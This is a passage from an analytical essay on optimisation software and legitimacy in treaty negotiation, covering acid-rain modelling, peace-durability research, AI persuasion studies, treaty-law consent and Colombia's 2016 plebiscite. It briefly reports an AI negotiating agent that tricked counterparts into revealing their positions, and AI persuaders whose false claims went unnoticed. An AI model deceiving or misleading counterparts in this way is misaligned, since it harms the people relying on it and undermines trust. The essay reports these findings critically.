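Here xₖ is the emissions of source k, fₖ is the cost of reducing them to that level, T is the table of coefficients, and b is the most sulphur that may fall on each square. Policy-makers supplied the limits l and u on individual sources. RAINS therefore applied the sum rule to costs, so a euro counted the same whichever country paid it. Altman and colleagues, who extended the model to deal with uncertain costs, noted that analysts could weight the risk to each country in inverse proportion to its GDP, so that a risk of overspending would count for more in a poorer country. Choosing those weights would be a decision about fairness.

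The environmental target, b, came from the negotiators. Scientists could estimate a critical load for each square, the amount of sulphur below which they expected no significant damage in the long run. According to Førsund (1999), in *Modelling Transboundary Air Pollution*, no participating country had any difficulty with critical loads as a fair goal. But meeting them everywhere at once would have cost too much, so the governments had to agree on how much damage to tolerate in the meantime, and fairness is harder to define there. They accepted a principle called gap closure, which the Norwegian meteorologist Anton Eliassen had introduced. Every square moves the same percentage of the way from its deposition in some base year towards its critical load:

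> target = critical load + (1 − g) × (deposition in base year − critical load)

For the Oslo Protocol, g was 60%. A square with a deposition of 10 units and a critical load of 2 would get a target of 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.2.

Altman and colleagues give the base year as 1990, but Førsund gives it as 1980. The choice affects the result because it determines how much credit countries get for cuts they have already made. If 14 units fell on the same square in 1980, using that year as the base gives the square a target of 6.8, which leaves much less to clean up.

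Once the negotiators had set the target, they could also use the model to find out what it cost. Førsund shows that the solution attaches a "shadow price" to each square, the amount by which total costs would fall if that square's target were one unit looser. The price is zero for squares where less sulphur falls than the target allows. This is a useful feature of constraints in general, because negotiators can learn the price of a condition before deciding whether to keep it, and the program cannot trade it away.

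European policy-makers had also looked at the alternative of putting the environment into the objective by giving damage a monetary value. *Separating analysis from politics* finds that they repeatedly investigated this kind of cost-benefit analysis but got little use from the results. They could, however, negotiate over a limit on deposition. That precedent is encouraging for anyone who would prefer to treat legitimacy as a constraint, though sulphur has the great advantage of being measurable with instruments.

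The signed commitments kept the model's principle of unequal cuts but departed from the least-cost solution wherever governments needed more time or would not accept their share. Altman and colleagues report that the extent of the cuts in the treaty was based on RAINS runs, and the obligations varied by country, as the optimum required. But the optimisation was static, with one level of emissions per source for a single target year, so governments had to negotiate the pace. Britain, for example, undertook to reduce its emissions from their 1980 level by 50% by 2000, 70% by 2005 and 80% by 2010. InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, notes that the approach aimed to reach critical loads gradually and recognised that one step would not be enough.

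They also needed ratification, which no variable in the model represented. The United Nations' treaty record for the *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1994) lists 28 signatories and 29 parties. The protocol opened for signature in Oslo in June 1994 and entered into force in August 1998, which left four years for domestic procedures. Calculating a minimum cost for the whole of Europe requires assuming that every source takes part, but a government that disliked its target could decline to be bound.

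The diplomats probably accepted the optimiser mainly because they controlled the goal. *From Economic Activities to Critical Load Exceedances in Europe* describes the role of such models as working out the reductions needed to meet "politically established targets". The participating countries also supplied much of the information behind the cost curves, and IIASA says that the talks adopted cost-effectiveness as a guiding rationale. The governments had agreed on what the model should work out before it produced a result. The CSIS simulator has no such mandate, because a think tank chose the provisions, the stakeholders and the method for setting the thresholds. The parties to a negotiation could give it one, without changing the mathematics, by adopting those choices or replacing them with their own.

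Even so, setting the goal gave governments less control than it might seem. Patt, in *Analytic Frameworks and Politics*, argues that policy-makers, wanting to act quickly, ignored or overlooked the politics and uncertainties in the modelling, and that for a while critical loads seemed less value-laden than they were. For example, Førsund explains that a single square can contain thousands of ecosystems, each with its own critical load, and that the usual way to get one figure for the square was to leave 5% of the ecosystem area unprotected. Deciding that the most sensitive 5% of a region's lakes and forests may go on acidifying is a political judgement, even when negotiators receive it as a scientific constant.

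## Public acceptance and durability as measurable stand-ins for legitimacy

The acid-rain negotiators could argue over a limit because instruments measure sulphur. Researchers cannot directly measure legitimacy, the right to bind people to an agreement, but they can collect evidence of how people react to it. They can poll the public on whether it accepts a treaty, use historians' ratings of how fairly the parties negotiated, and count the years before fighting resumes. If these measures track legitimacy closely enough, a designer could put one of them into an objective function without settling the philosophical questions about legitimacy.

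### Legitimacy as recognition

The case for measurement is strongest if legitimacy is a belief. Abiri (2026), a legal scholar, takes this view in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* and uses the word only for perceived legitimacy. The paper is about the power that search engines, social media and AI models have over their users, but the definition also applies to a treaty. Social media companies gave people far more reach, yet still faced a crisis of legitimacy when the public asked why a handful of firms should set the rules. Abiri concludes that good performance doesn't guarantee recognition. For a designer of negotiation software, this means that the satisfaction scores don't fully capture legitimacy, but a survey could measure what they miss.

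Abiri credits this definition to David Beetham, although it is closer to Max Weber's. Abiri proposes no score for legitimacy, and treats the question of who has the right to set a system's objectives as separate from how well the system pursues them. A defender of measurement can accept that legitimacy is a belief without sharing these reservations. A good survey would then measure legitimacy directly, not through a proxy.

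The survey should ask "Should people who dislike this treaty still keep to it?" rather than "Are you satisfied with the treaty?", which only measures what people think of its content. The first question comes close to the content-independent reason for compliance that Buchanan and Keohane describe. A resident of the river valley who wanted a different border could still answer yes to it.

In *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020), Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an online experiment with 572 people, comparing decisions by EU politicians alone, by an AI system alone, and by politicians and AI together. Respondents rated politicians alone highest on input legitimacy, but saw no difference between politicians alone and politicians with AI on the process or its results. They tended to regard decisions by AI alone as illegitimate. These findings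 might encourage a foreign ministry that uses AI only for advice, though respondents were judging a short description of a hypothetical arrangement and did not have to live under its decisions.

### Fair talks, fair terms and lasting peace

Druckman and Albin, in *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements*, studied 16 agreements to end civil wars, most of them from the early 1990s. Coders scored each agreement on four principles of distributive justice (equality, proportionality, compensation for past harm, and need), from 0 if the principle was absent to 2 if the agreement would have been fundamentally different without it. Two coders working independently gave very similar scores, with a correlation of 0.87. The study measured durability mainly with an existing scale that rates each agreement as a failure, a partial success or a success.

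The four principles together had a correlation of 0.56 with durability. Nearly all of this came from equality, which had a correlation of 0.76 on its own. The correlations for proportionality, compensation and need were between 0.10 and 0.16, too low to be meaningful with so few cases.

Researchers can also code the fairness of the talks themselves. Albin and Druckman (2012), in *Equality Matters*, found that fair procedures were associated with agreements based on equality, and that equality accounted for the link between fair procedures and durability. A fair process helps produce equal terms but doesn't guarantee them. Wagner and Druckman (2016), in *Drivers of Durable Peace*, list the four procedural principles: transparency, fair representation, fair treatment, and voluntary agreement, meaning the parties accept proposals freely.

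Wagner and Druckman also distinguish a stable agreement from a durable peace. An agreement is stable if it ends large-scale violence and the peacekeepers can go home without fear of the war restarting, judged over two years. Their index of durable peace covers eight years, and asks whether former enemies have reconciled and whether the country has rebuilt its police, army, courts and elections. It began with an economic component too, but this turned out to be unrelated to the other parts, so they left it out of the main analysis. These are their scores for five of the agreements:

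| Agreement | Equality (0–2) | All four distributive principles (0–8) | Procedural justice | Stable agreement (1–3) | Durable peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambique, 1992 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 3 | 2.52 |
| Guatemala, 1996 | 2 | 3.25 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.23 |
| Bosnia, 1995 | 1.67 | 3.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 1.97 |
| Rwanda, 1993 | 1 | 4 | 0.79 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Sierra Leone, 1996 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.83 |
| Average of all 16 | 1.27 | 2.89 | 0.79 | 2 | 1.86 |

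Across the 16 cases, the stability of agreements has a correlation of 0.80 with durable peace. Procedural justice has a correlation of 0.67 with stability and 0.66 with reconciliation. Equality has no significant direct link to durable peace, but seems to contribute to it by making agreements more stable.

The sample has only sixteen cases, and the results depend on how the researchers treat the awkward ones. Druckman and Albin dropped Rwanda because its president had signed under pressure, and they downgraded El Salvador from a success to a partial success because its promised economic and social reforms never happened. Both decisions are defensible, but in Wagner and Druckman's table, which keeps Rwanda and El Salvador's original score, the correlation between the four principles and stability is 0.40 instead of 0.56 and is no longer statistically significant. The correlation between equality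 and stability hardly changes. Easier conflicts may also produce both fairer terms and longer peace. When Druckman and Albin controlled for each conflict's difficulty, the correlation for the four principles fell from 0.56 to 0.46.

*Justice Matters* (Druckman and Wagner, 2019), a larger study, makes the link more convincing. It analysed 50 agreements from 1957 to 2008 and found a path from fair talks to fair terms, then to a stable agreement and then to durable peace. The justice variables had a stronger effect on durable peace than a range of variables describing the context and the conflict. Civil wars differ from disputes between states, but *The role of justice in historical negotiations* (Wagner and Druckman, 2012) applied the same kind of coding to 11 negotiations between governments.

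A tool that predicted durability would often favour fair procedures and equal terms, which supports using durability as a proxy for legitimacy. It would be much less likely to favour compensation. If reparations for victims make no detectable difference to whether a peace lasts, a program that maximises durability will drop them whenever including them has any drawback.

### How the other side felt about the deal

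Negotiation researchers also measure subjective value, which is how the parties feel afterwards about the terms, the process, the relationship and themselves. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition between AI negotiators that used this measure in its scoring. The 253 entrants, from more than 50 countries, wrote instructions for a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and the resulting agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. The organisers scored each agent on the value it claimed for itself, the total value it created, how quickly it reached agreement, and the impression it left on its counterpart.

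The agent that claimed the most value tricked other agents into revealing their positions. Its counterparts rated it so badly that it ranked in the bottom 4% on subjective value, which kept it from winning overall. The best all-round agent, which prepared carefully before each negotiation, ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for subjective value. Including the counterparts' ratings in the score therefore penalised a form of cheating that a score based only on value claimed would have rewarded.

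The counterparts who gave the ratings were also AI agents. Vaccaro and colleagues compared their ratings with those of people who had negotiated against the same kinds of agent and found a correlation of 0.54, so the two are related but far from interchangeable. Subjective value also depends on manners. Agents instructed to be warm thanked their counterparts more often and got better ratings. A charming envoy who takes the other side's water might therefore do well on this measure, at least until the dry season, when the other side feels the shortage.

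### Remesh in Libya and the Habermas Machine

These measures all assess a negotiation or an agreement from the outside, but other systems make people's endorsement part of the process. One is Remesh, a platform the United Nations used in Libya in 2020 during talks on a new government. A moderator asks an open question and participants type their answers. Each participant then sees a sample of the other answers and indicates which ones they agree with. Participants can't read a thousand answers in a few minutes, so the software uses these reactions to estimate how each of them would have voted on the answers they did not see. The moderator gets a list of answers with the estimated support for each, broken down by region or age if needed.

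In Libya this gave the mediators a quick picture of opinion in a country where travel was dangerous, and it let ordinary people raise their own concerns, which a fixed questionnaire cannot do. It reached only people with an internet connection who were willing to take part. A forum of 75 Libyans selected by the UN still made the decisions. In November 2020 the forum agreed to hold national elections on 24 December 2021, but they did not take place. Consultation could show that a proposal had support but could not make the armed factions and rival candidates carry it out.

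*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), by Andrew Konya of Remesh, Turan and colleagues, goes much further. It proposes recording the "will of humanity" as a table in which each row holds one person's considered judgements about possible futures, and using that table to steer governments and AI systems. Reaching a decision from the table requires a rule for combining the rows, and Konya and colleagues explicitly take no position on which rule is right. The designer therefore still faces the earlier choice between adding the scores up, multiplying the gains and protecting the worst-off. Konya and colleagues also want the resulting signal to be "universally legitimate", which makes legitimacy a condition the measurement has to meet, so the measurement cannot also define legitimacy.

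The Habermas Machine is trained to produce statements that a group will endorse. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's common view. A second model, trained on earlier participants' ratings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system produces a revised version. The system therefore optimises for the group's predicted endorsement, which is not the same as its actual agreement.

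In studies with 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer and less biased. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements gave weight to dissenters' criticisms as well as to the majority's opinion. The team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the UK population.

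Melanie Garson, who studies conflict resolution at University College London, objected that some minorities may be too small to influence a group statement but could still suffer most from the result. She also said that participants get no chance to develop empathy by explaining their feelings to one another. This second objection is serious for a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who based legitimacy on people giving each other reasons and answering them. Participants in this system write only to a machine. Two delegations could endorse a communiqué written this way without either understanding why the other wanted it.

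### Acceptance after persuasion

People can come to accept an agreement because it improved or because someone persuaded them, and AI has become very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI system.

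The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and earned bonuses for success. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of human persuaders.

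The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

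Suppose 60% of the valley's residents oppose Draft One, and a government arranges a conversation like this for each of them. If 48% of the opponents change their minds and nobody else does, support rises from 40% to about 69%. The text of the treaty is unchanged, and the interim president's mandate is still expired. This estimate is close to a worst case, since the participants in the experiments were paid volunteers, and few people would talk to a government chatbot for 14 minutes without being paid.

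The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A second survey a year later would therefore show that much of the increase was temporary, but a parliament might already have ratified the treaty based on the first survey.

Governments have always campaigned for their treaties, and there is nothing wrong with doing so truthfully. But an approval figure of 69% could come from an honest campaign or a dishonest one. To find out which, a pollster would have to check the facts behind people's support, as a surveyor following Beetham would, and would then be recording more than belief.

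### Dayton

The Dayton agreement ended the Bosnian war in 1995, after about 100,000 deaths, and the country has not returned to war. Bosnia's constitution is an annex to the agreement, and the public never voted on it. The constitution divides power equally between Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs, which it calls "constituent peoples". Each has one seat in the three-member presidency and five of the 15 seats in the upper house of parliament.

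Dervo Sejdić is Roma and Jakob Finci is Jewish, so neither could stand for either body. When Finci asked the election commission, it confirmed in writing that he was ineligible because of his Jewish origin. In *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the exclusion was discriminatory. The court accepted that the rules had helped to end a brutal war, when peace depended on the approval of the three peoples, but held that this no longer justified excluding everyone else completely. Fifteen years after the judgment, Bosnia had still not changed the rules.

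Dayton scores fairly well on most of the academic measures. Its equality score is 1.67 out of 2, against an average of 1.27, and its score for durable peace is also above average. Albin and Druckman found that equal shares of political authority were one of the two kinds of equality most closely associated with durability. A presidency with one seat for each of the three peoples is a clear example of equal shares, but it also excluded Sejdić and Finci. This exclusion is not reflected in the coding, which measures equality between the parties to the conflict, because Bosnia's Roma and Jews were not a party.

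An opinion poll would probably have missed the problem too. In the 2013 census, fewer than 4% of Bosnians identified with none of the three peoples. If all of them rejected the constitution, national approval would fall by less than four points, which is about the margin of error of an ordinary poll.

Durability has a more specific bias, towards groups that have armies. Whether a war restarts depends mainly on them, so a long peace is evidence that they found the terms tolerable. A program that maximised durability in 1995 would have needed to satisfy the three peoples but not to include anyone else. That might have been right as an emergency measure, since more years of war would have been far worse for Bosnia's Roma and Jews too. But the same objective would have given the program no reason to revise the arrangement in 2009, because the peace was holding.

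### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the better-known version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A simple model shows why. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that legitimacy were a quantity L, and that a draft's approval score were L plus E, where E is everything else that affects approval, such as a good spokesman or a one-sided broadcast. If L and E vary independently across the drafts, each following a bell curve, then for a draft that scores s points above average:

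> expected L above average = s × V(L) / (V(L) + V(E))

V is the variance, which measures how widely something varies. If L and E vary equally, a draft that scores 20 points above average can be expected to be 10 points more legitimate than average, so the score is a reasonably informative proxy. It becomes less informative when someone has the means and a motive to change it without changing legitimacy. If the government gets a persuasion system that triples the spread of E, the variance of E becomes nine times as large, and the same 20 points indicate only 2 points of legitimacy.

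In this model, a higher score is still weak evidence of greater legitimacy. That no longer holds when the easiest way to raise the score reduces legitimacy. For example, if most residents dislike a clause that protects a minority's schools, removing it will raise approval, and a program that searches ten thousand drafts for the highest approval will select drafts without it.

Rwanda's Arusha Accords of August 1993 show that an agreement can have the features of a lasting peace without the causes. They score 4 for the four distributive principles, the third-highest score of the 16 agreements, but the genocide began the following April. Druckman and Albin explain that an embattled president had signed because it was his least bad option in the short run, so the principles had no effect in practice. Terms based on these principles probably predict peace because parties willing to live together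 tend to write them. A program that learned the correlation could write such terms into every draft, whether or not the parties intended to keep them.

Institutions can also game the measures without any software. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation publishes rules and holds consultations that change nothing. Legal form can persuade people by itself. Abiri cites survey research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which respondents saw even online censorship as more legitimate when the authorities had followed legal form, although there was no guarantee of rights or independent courts.

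### Several measures, audited together

Supporters of measurement can reply that nobody has to rely on a single number. It is harder to game a poll, a procedural score and a durability forecast together than any one of them alone. The negotiation competition supports this, since the agent that cheated ranked first on one measure and near the bottom on another. Medicine and economics also depend on imperfect indicators, and people in those fields generally respond to a bad one by adding better ones.

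We think this reply is right as far as it goes, but its success depends on how the measures are combined and whether they miss different things. If a designer averages them into one score, that score becomes the new target and Goodhart's law applies to it. It works better to rank drafts by some of the measures and keep the others as a check that the program has no access to. Combining measures can also hide a failure. The procedural score includes voluntary agreement as one of its four principles, yet Rwanda, whose president signed under pressure, gets 0.79, exactly the average for the 16 cases. A separate minimum for voluntariness might have flagged this case.

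Dayton is a harder case because the measures largely agree and all focus on the same three groups: Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. Adding a fourth index of relations between those groups would not have helped, but reporting approval separately for each minority would have, if the designer had thought to include Roma and Jews and the pollsters had interviewed enough of them.

Sejdić and Finci found the problem, which no index had detected, by trying to stand for office and then going to court. Abiri's principle of contestation, which requires a credible second look at decisions that people dispute, would allow for complaints like theirs. An advantage of a complaints procedure is that its designer doesn't need to know in advance who has been left out, although somebody with the power to change the agreement still has to act on its findings.

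## Consent and the freedom to refuse it

Sejdić and Finci could challenge Bosnia's constitution in court, but nobody had asked them or any other Bosnian voter to agree to it. Polls and durability scores measure how people react to an agreement. Consent is an act by which an authorised party binds itself, knowing the terms and being free to refuse. Acts leave records, so a program might be able to look up consent, whereas it could only estimate opinion.

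### The conditions of consent in treaty law

Four conditions are packed into that definition. The party needs the authority to bind whomever it claims to bind, it has to know what it is agreeing to, it has to be free to say no, and it has to do something that counts as saying yes. If each condition is worth 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't, then:

> valid consent = authority × information × voluntariness × act

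The result is 1 only if all four are 1. A minister who signs an excellent treaty with a gun to her head has not consented. Consent acts as a constraint here, because the quality of the treaty can't make up for the lack of it.

Governments agreed on their own version of these conditions in 1969. The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980) sets out the rules, which apply to written treaties between states:

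| Condition | Rule | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The signatory holds "full powers" (a document naming her as the state's representative) or an office that makes them unnecessary, such as foreign minister (Article 7) | Yes, in most cases |
| Act | The state signs, ratifies, exchanges documents or uses any other means the parties have agreed on (Article 11) | Yes |
| Consent of other states | A treaty does not bind a state outside it without that state's consent (Article 34), which it must give in writing (Article 35) | Yes, for states only |
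| Information | A state may withdraw its consent if another negotiating state obtained it by fraud (Article 49) | In part |
| Voluntariness | Consent has no effect if someone coerced the representative (Article 51), and a treaty is void if unlawful force procured it (Article 52) | Not from the file alone |

Clerks already make the easier checks on consent. Most large treaties have a depositary, a government or organisation that keeps the original and must check whether each signature and ratification is in proper form. Software could do this for every draft, and it could flag any clause that puts a duty on a state that is not taking part in the talks.

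In the river valley, the interim president's mandate ran out in the spring, but foreign governments still see a head of state, who needs no documents to prove authority to conclude a treaty. Under Article 46, a country can escape a treaty signed in breach of its own law only if the breach was manifest and the rule fundamentally important. An expired presidency probably qualifies, because other governments can easily check when the mandate ended, but a skipped committee hearing would not. The program would therefore need information about the country's constitution and about how obvious the breach would have been to the other side. Articles 34 and 35 do not protect the forty thousand residents, since they are not a state and their own government consents on their behalf.

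Fraud is harder to check because a competent fraudster leaves no evidence in the record. The Convention also treats it more leniently than coercion. A defrauded state may accept the treaty anyway, and under Article 45 it loses its right to object if it learns the truth and carries on as before. That article does not extend to coercion, so a coerced treaty does not become valid because the victim later tolerates it. A designer could reproduce this distinction by having the system issue a warning for suspected fraud, which the deceived party could dismiss, and block coerced agreements with no option to override.

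### What bombardment does to a threshold

The CSIS simulator sets a minimum for each party, its no-deal value. This looks like a test of whether a party agrees voluntarily, since a party that would be better off leaving presumably stays only if something is holding it there.

Suppose a state has a no-deal value of 4 and scores a draft at 3, so it refuses. Its neighbour then spends a winter bombing its power stations, and its no-deal value falls to 2. The draft is unchanged and the state still scores it at 3, but it now clears the threshold, so under this rule the effect of the bombing counts as willingness.

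The Nash product, which multiplies the parties' gains over having no deal, carries the effect into the ranking. Say the attacker's no-deal value stays at 4. A harsh draft is worth 8 to the attacker and 3 to the state under attack, while a mild one is worth 6 and 5:

| No-deal value of the attacked state | Harsh draft | Mild draft |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | excluded | 2 × 1 = **2** |
| 2 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 3 = **6** |
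| 0 | 4 × 3 = **12** | 2 × 5 = 10 |

With enough bombing, the program recommends the harsh draft.

This is fine as a forecast. CSIS works from bargaining theory, in which wars end once the parties see more benefit in peace than in fighting on, and force is one of the ways they negotiate. But a forecast of acceptance is different from a finding of consent, because a military collapse would make a country more likely to accept terms without making its acceptance any more voluntary. The lab's analysts seem aware of the difference. In November 2025, CSIS judged the territorial terms of Donald Trump's plan effectively impossible for a sovereign Ukraine to "accept voluntarily", and least likely to win acceptance "absent a dramatic Ukrainian military collapse".

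A designer could fix the no-deal value at its level before the unlawful force began. The threshold would then be 4, and the harsh draft would fail in every row. But someone would have to pick the date, and for Ukraine the choice between early 2014 and early 2022 would matter a great deal. They would also have to estimate how the country would have fared without the war. A worse problem is that the program would hide a draft worth 3 from a government whose no-deal value has fallen to 0, even though that government may badly want it.

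### Peace treaties and the law of coercion

Every peace treaty is made under pressure, so a strict test of voluntariness seems to rule them all out. Yet for centuries lawyers enforced coerced treaties. Rasmussen (2025), in *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars*, cites the eighteenth-century jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, who argued that a state which could not rely on its enemy to keep the peace terms would have no reason to negotiate and would have to seek the enemy's complete destruction. Victims needed binding treaties as much as victors did, because they relied on concessions to stop their losses.

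That argument weakened once states outlawed war. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the League of Nations declared that its members should not recognise treaties brought about by prohibited force. The Munich Agreement then made it hard to believe that a coerced treaty at least spares the weaker side a war. Rasmussen explains that Article 52 makes such treaties void, and not merely open to challenge by the victim, partly to give states less reason to attack each other. The rule therefore protects more than the consent of the state that signed, and it would fail if victims could waive it, because aggressors would force them to.

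Article 52 applies to force only when it violates the United Nations Charter, so a state fighting in lawful self-defence can press its attacker for terms. Under Article 75, the Convention also leaves intact any treaty obligation that an aggressor incurs as a result of measures taken under the Charter. Economic pressure is mostly outside the rule. The states that adopted the Convention also condemned political and economic coercion, but they did so in a non-binding declaration, as the online law journal Just Security points out.

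The minerals agreement that Ukraine signed with the United States in April 2025 fell into this gap. *Coercion and Consequences*, from the TRT World Research Centre, the research arm of Turkey's state broadcaster, attributes Kyiv's return to the talks to an American threat to suspend military aid. The United States had not attacked Ukraine, and Just Security raises the question of whether a state can taint an agreement merely by taking advantage of an unlawful situation that a third state created.

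Russian missiles and the loss of American aid both lower Ukraine's no-deal value, while sanctions lower Russia's. If each lowers the value from 4 to 2, a program given only the numbers can't tell a void treaty from a valid one obtained by hard bargaining. It would also need a record of what caused each change and whether the cause was lawful. Official findings on lawfulness are scarce. *Peace Treaties in the Shadow of Force* notes that in most wars between states the Security Council neither identifies an aggressor nor takes part in making the peace.

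Lawyers also disagree about how far Article 52 reaches. Rasmussen holds that it invalidates treaties that transfer territory from a victim to an aggressor, and that a peace agreement is more likely to be lawful if a lasting ceasefire or the Security Council's approval comes first. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, a German international-law blog, replies that "pure" peace treaties are widely thought to fall outside the article. The version carried by IFHV, a research institute in Bochum, argues that if Ukraine's consent counts as free only after a ceasefire, Vladimir Putin can prevent any settlement with concessions by refusing to stop the attacks. *Could VCLT 52 Block a Peace Treaty Entailing Territory Transfer* (2026) likewise rejects reading Article 52 as an absolute ban on territorial agreements after a war.

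Practice since 1945 helps only a little. Rasmussen finds that peace treaties have overwhelmingly respected the prohibition. *Peace Treaties in the Shadow of Force* finds that parties have not invoked force as a ground for invalidity. Both findings could be true because few treaties reward aggressors, or because a state too weak to refuse a treaty usually cannot denounce it later either.

We think the objection succeeds against a program that rejects every draft written while one side is under attack, since that would exclude ceasefires and prisoner exchanges, which take nothing from the victim. It is much less convincing when a clause gives the attacker what it attacked to get. A sensible tool would flag those clauses for a lawyer, explain why, and keep them visible to the negotiator.

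### Actual, hypothetical and predicted consent

In the cases so far, the party has agreed to something. An AI model can estimate what a party would agree to, which makes it tempting not to ask. The estimate may be of predicted consent, which is what the party would agree to as things stand, or of hypothetical consent, which is what it would agree to under conditions that may never occur, such as full information and equal power. A prediction can be tested by asking the party, but nobody can check a claim about hypothetical consent if those conditions never occur.

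Dworkin's 1973 essay *The Original Position* made the best-known case against treating hypothetical agreement as binding. It criticises John Rawls, who derived principles of justice from what people would choose if they did not know their own talents or place in society. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he knew what it was worth. If he learns on Tuesday that it is valuable, no court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday.

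His poker example is closer to diplomacy. Halfway through a hand, the players discover that the deck is a card short. One wants to cancel the hand, but another, who is about to win, refuses. It would be fair to tell him that he would have accepted a rule cancelling such hands if someone had raised it before the game. But this only points out that the rule is fair, and if he had a good reply to that, his imaginary agreement would add nothing. He might also have agreed only because he was desperate to play, in which case he is better off for not having been asked.

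Dworkin allows an exception. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may reasonably ask whether he would consent to a transfusion. The man is already disposed to agree and would have said yes at the time, so he loses nothing by not being consulted. Some people affected by treaties are in a similar position, including refugees whom no official can reach, but most, like the residents of the river valley, can be contacted and asked.

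### A language model in the role of national leaders

In 2025, CSIS tried to predict governments' answers by prompting GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to play national leaders and answer survey questions about a Ukrainian settlement. The model used material that was mostly news articles from several countries. The researchers asked each question 1,000 times, averaged the answers, and compared them with what human experts had said.

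Both ruled out legal recognition of Russia's occupation, formal limits on Ukraine's defence industry and, for the time being, NATO membership for Ukraine. They thought sweeping accountability for war crimes was unlikely in the near term. They also expected that frozen Russian assets would not be spent directly on reconstruction, though the assets might back loans.

The experts and the model disagreed about how far each side would compromise. The experts thought Moscow might accept some Western help in rebuilding Ukraine's arms industry, while the model treated this as close to unacceptable. The model also placed Western commercial access to Ukrainian resources near a red line, six months after Kyiv and Washington had signed their minerals agreement. On Ukraine's side, it was stricter than the experts about territory, and it treated returning frozen assets to Russia as unacceptable, while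 the experts thought this could be traded. When the lab reran its survey a month later with a language model as judge, the results on resources were very positive, and the model rated NATO as more negotiable than the experts did.

Asking a model the same question 1,000 times makes the average precise. If the answers have a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale, the random error in the mean is about 2/√1000, or 0.06. Repetition doesn't reduce an error the model makes every time, because all the answers come from the same model. Agreement with the experts is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the experts and the model may both be drawing on the same news.

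Some consistent errors may depend on the country. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* (Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds) found that all eight models tested recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. A model with that tendency might portray Moscow as too accommodating, although in the Ukrainian exercise Moscow appeared less flexible than experts expected. Larger models would probably do better now. But nobody has compared any of these answers with a signed agreement, and the leaders concerned had authorised none of them. Jensen, the lab's director, told NPR in the report carried by WBGO (2025) that the model has no values and "just does math".

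### Colombia's 2016 plebiscite

Colombia's 2016 peace referendum allows predictions of public consent to be compared with an actual vote. That year the government finished a 297-page peace agreement with the FARC, the guerrilla army it had been fighting for half a century. President Juan Manuel Santos chose to put it to the public on 2 October. The last polls put Yes at between 55% and nearly 70%. No won with 50.2%, by fewer than 54,000 votes out of about 13 million, on a turnout below 38%.

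This can happen even if everyone tells the pollsters the truth. Suppose 60% of adults favour an agreement and 40% oppose it. If 33% of the supporters and 50% of the opponents vote, No wins with the votes of 20% of adults to 19.8% for Yes, even though most adults support the agreement. Analysts have blamed the actual result on many things, including overconfidence among Yes supporters and a hurricane on the Caribbean coast, where support was strong.

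Whatever caused the No vote, the government accepted that it could not carry on as if Yes had won, and it reopened the talks. The result gave the agreement's opponents more influence than they could have expected from the polls. The revised text required the FARC to declare its assets and use them to compensate victims, and it removed foreign judges from the special tribunal. FARC leaders could still stand for office, which was the main objection of many No voters.

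Santos did not hold a second plebiscite. Congress approved the revised accord at the end of November, by 75 to 0 in the Senate and 130 to 0 in the lower house. The party of Álvaro Uribe, the former president who had led the No campaign, walked out before the votes. Uribe's side argued that Congress could not overturn what the people had decided, and that the changes were cosmetic. The government answered that voters had rejected one text, that the new one met most of their objections, and that a fragile ceasefire might not survive another campaign. In December the Constitutional Court held that popular endorsement could be a process that Congress completes.

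Both sides had a case. Congress had a general mandate to legislate, but Santos had asked the voters about this particular agreement and then chose not to ask them about the revised one. In effect, his government predicted that enough No voters would accept the revision. A program with the constraint "the voters have approved this text" would have rejected the accord, and one with "the legislature has approved this text" would have passed it. Both constraints are clear yes-or-no tests, and the dispute was over which one should apply.

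### Whether a perfect prediction would be consent

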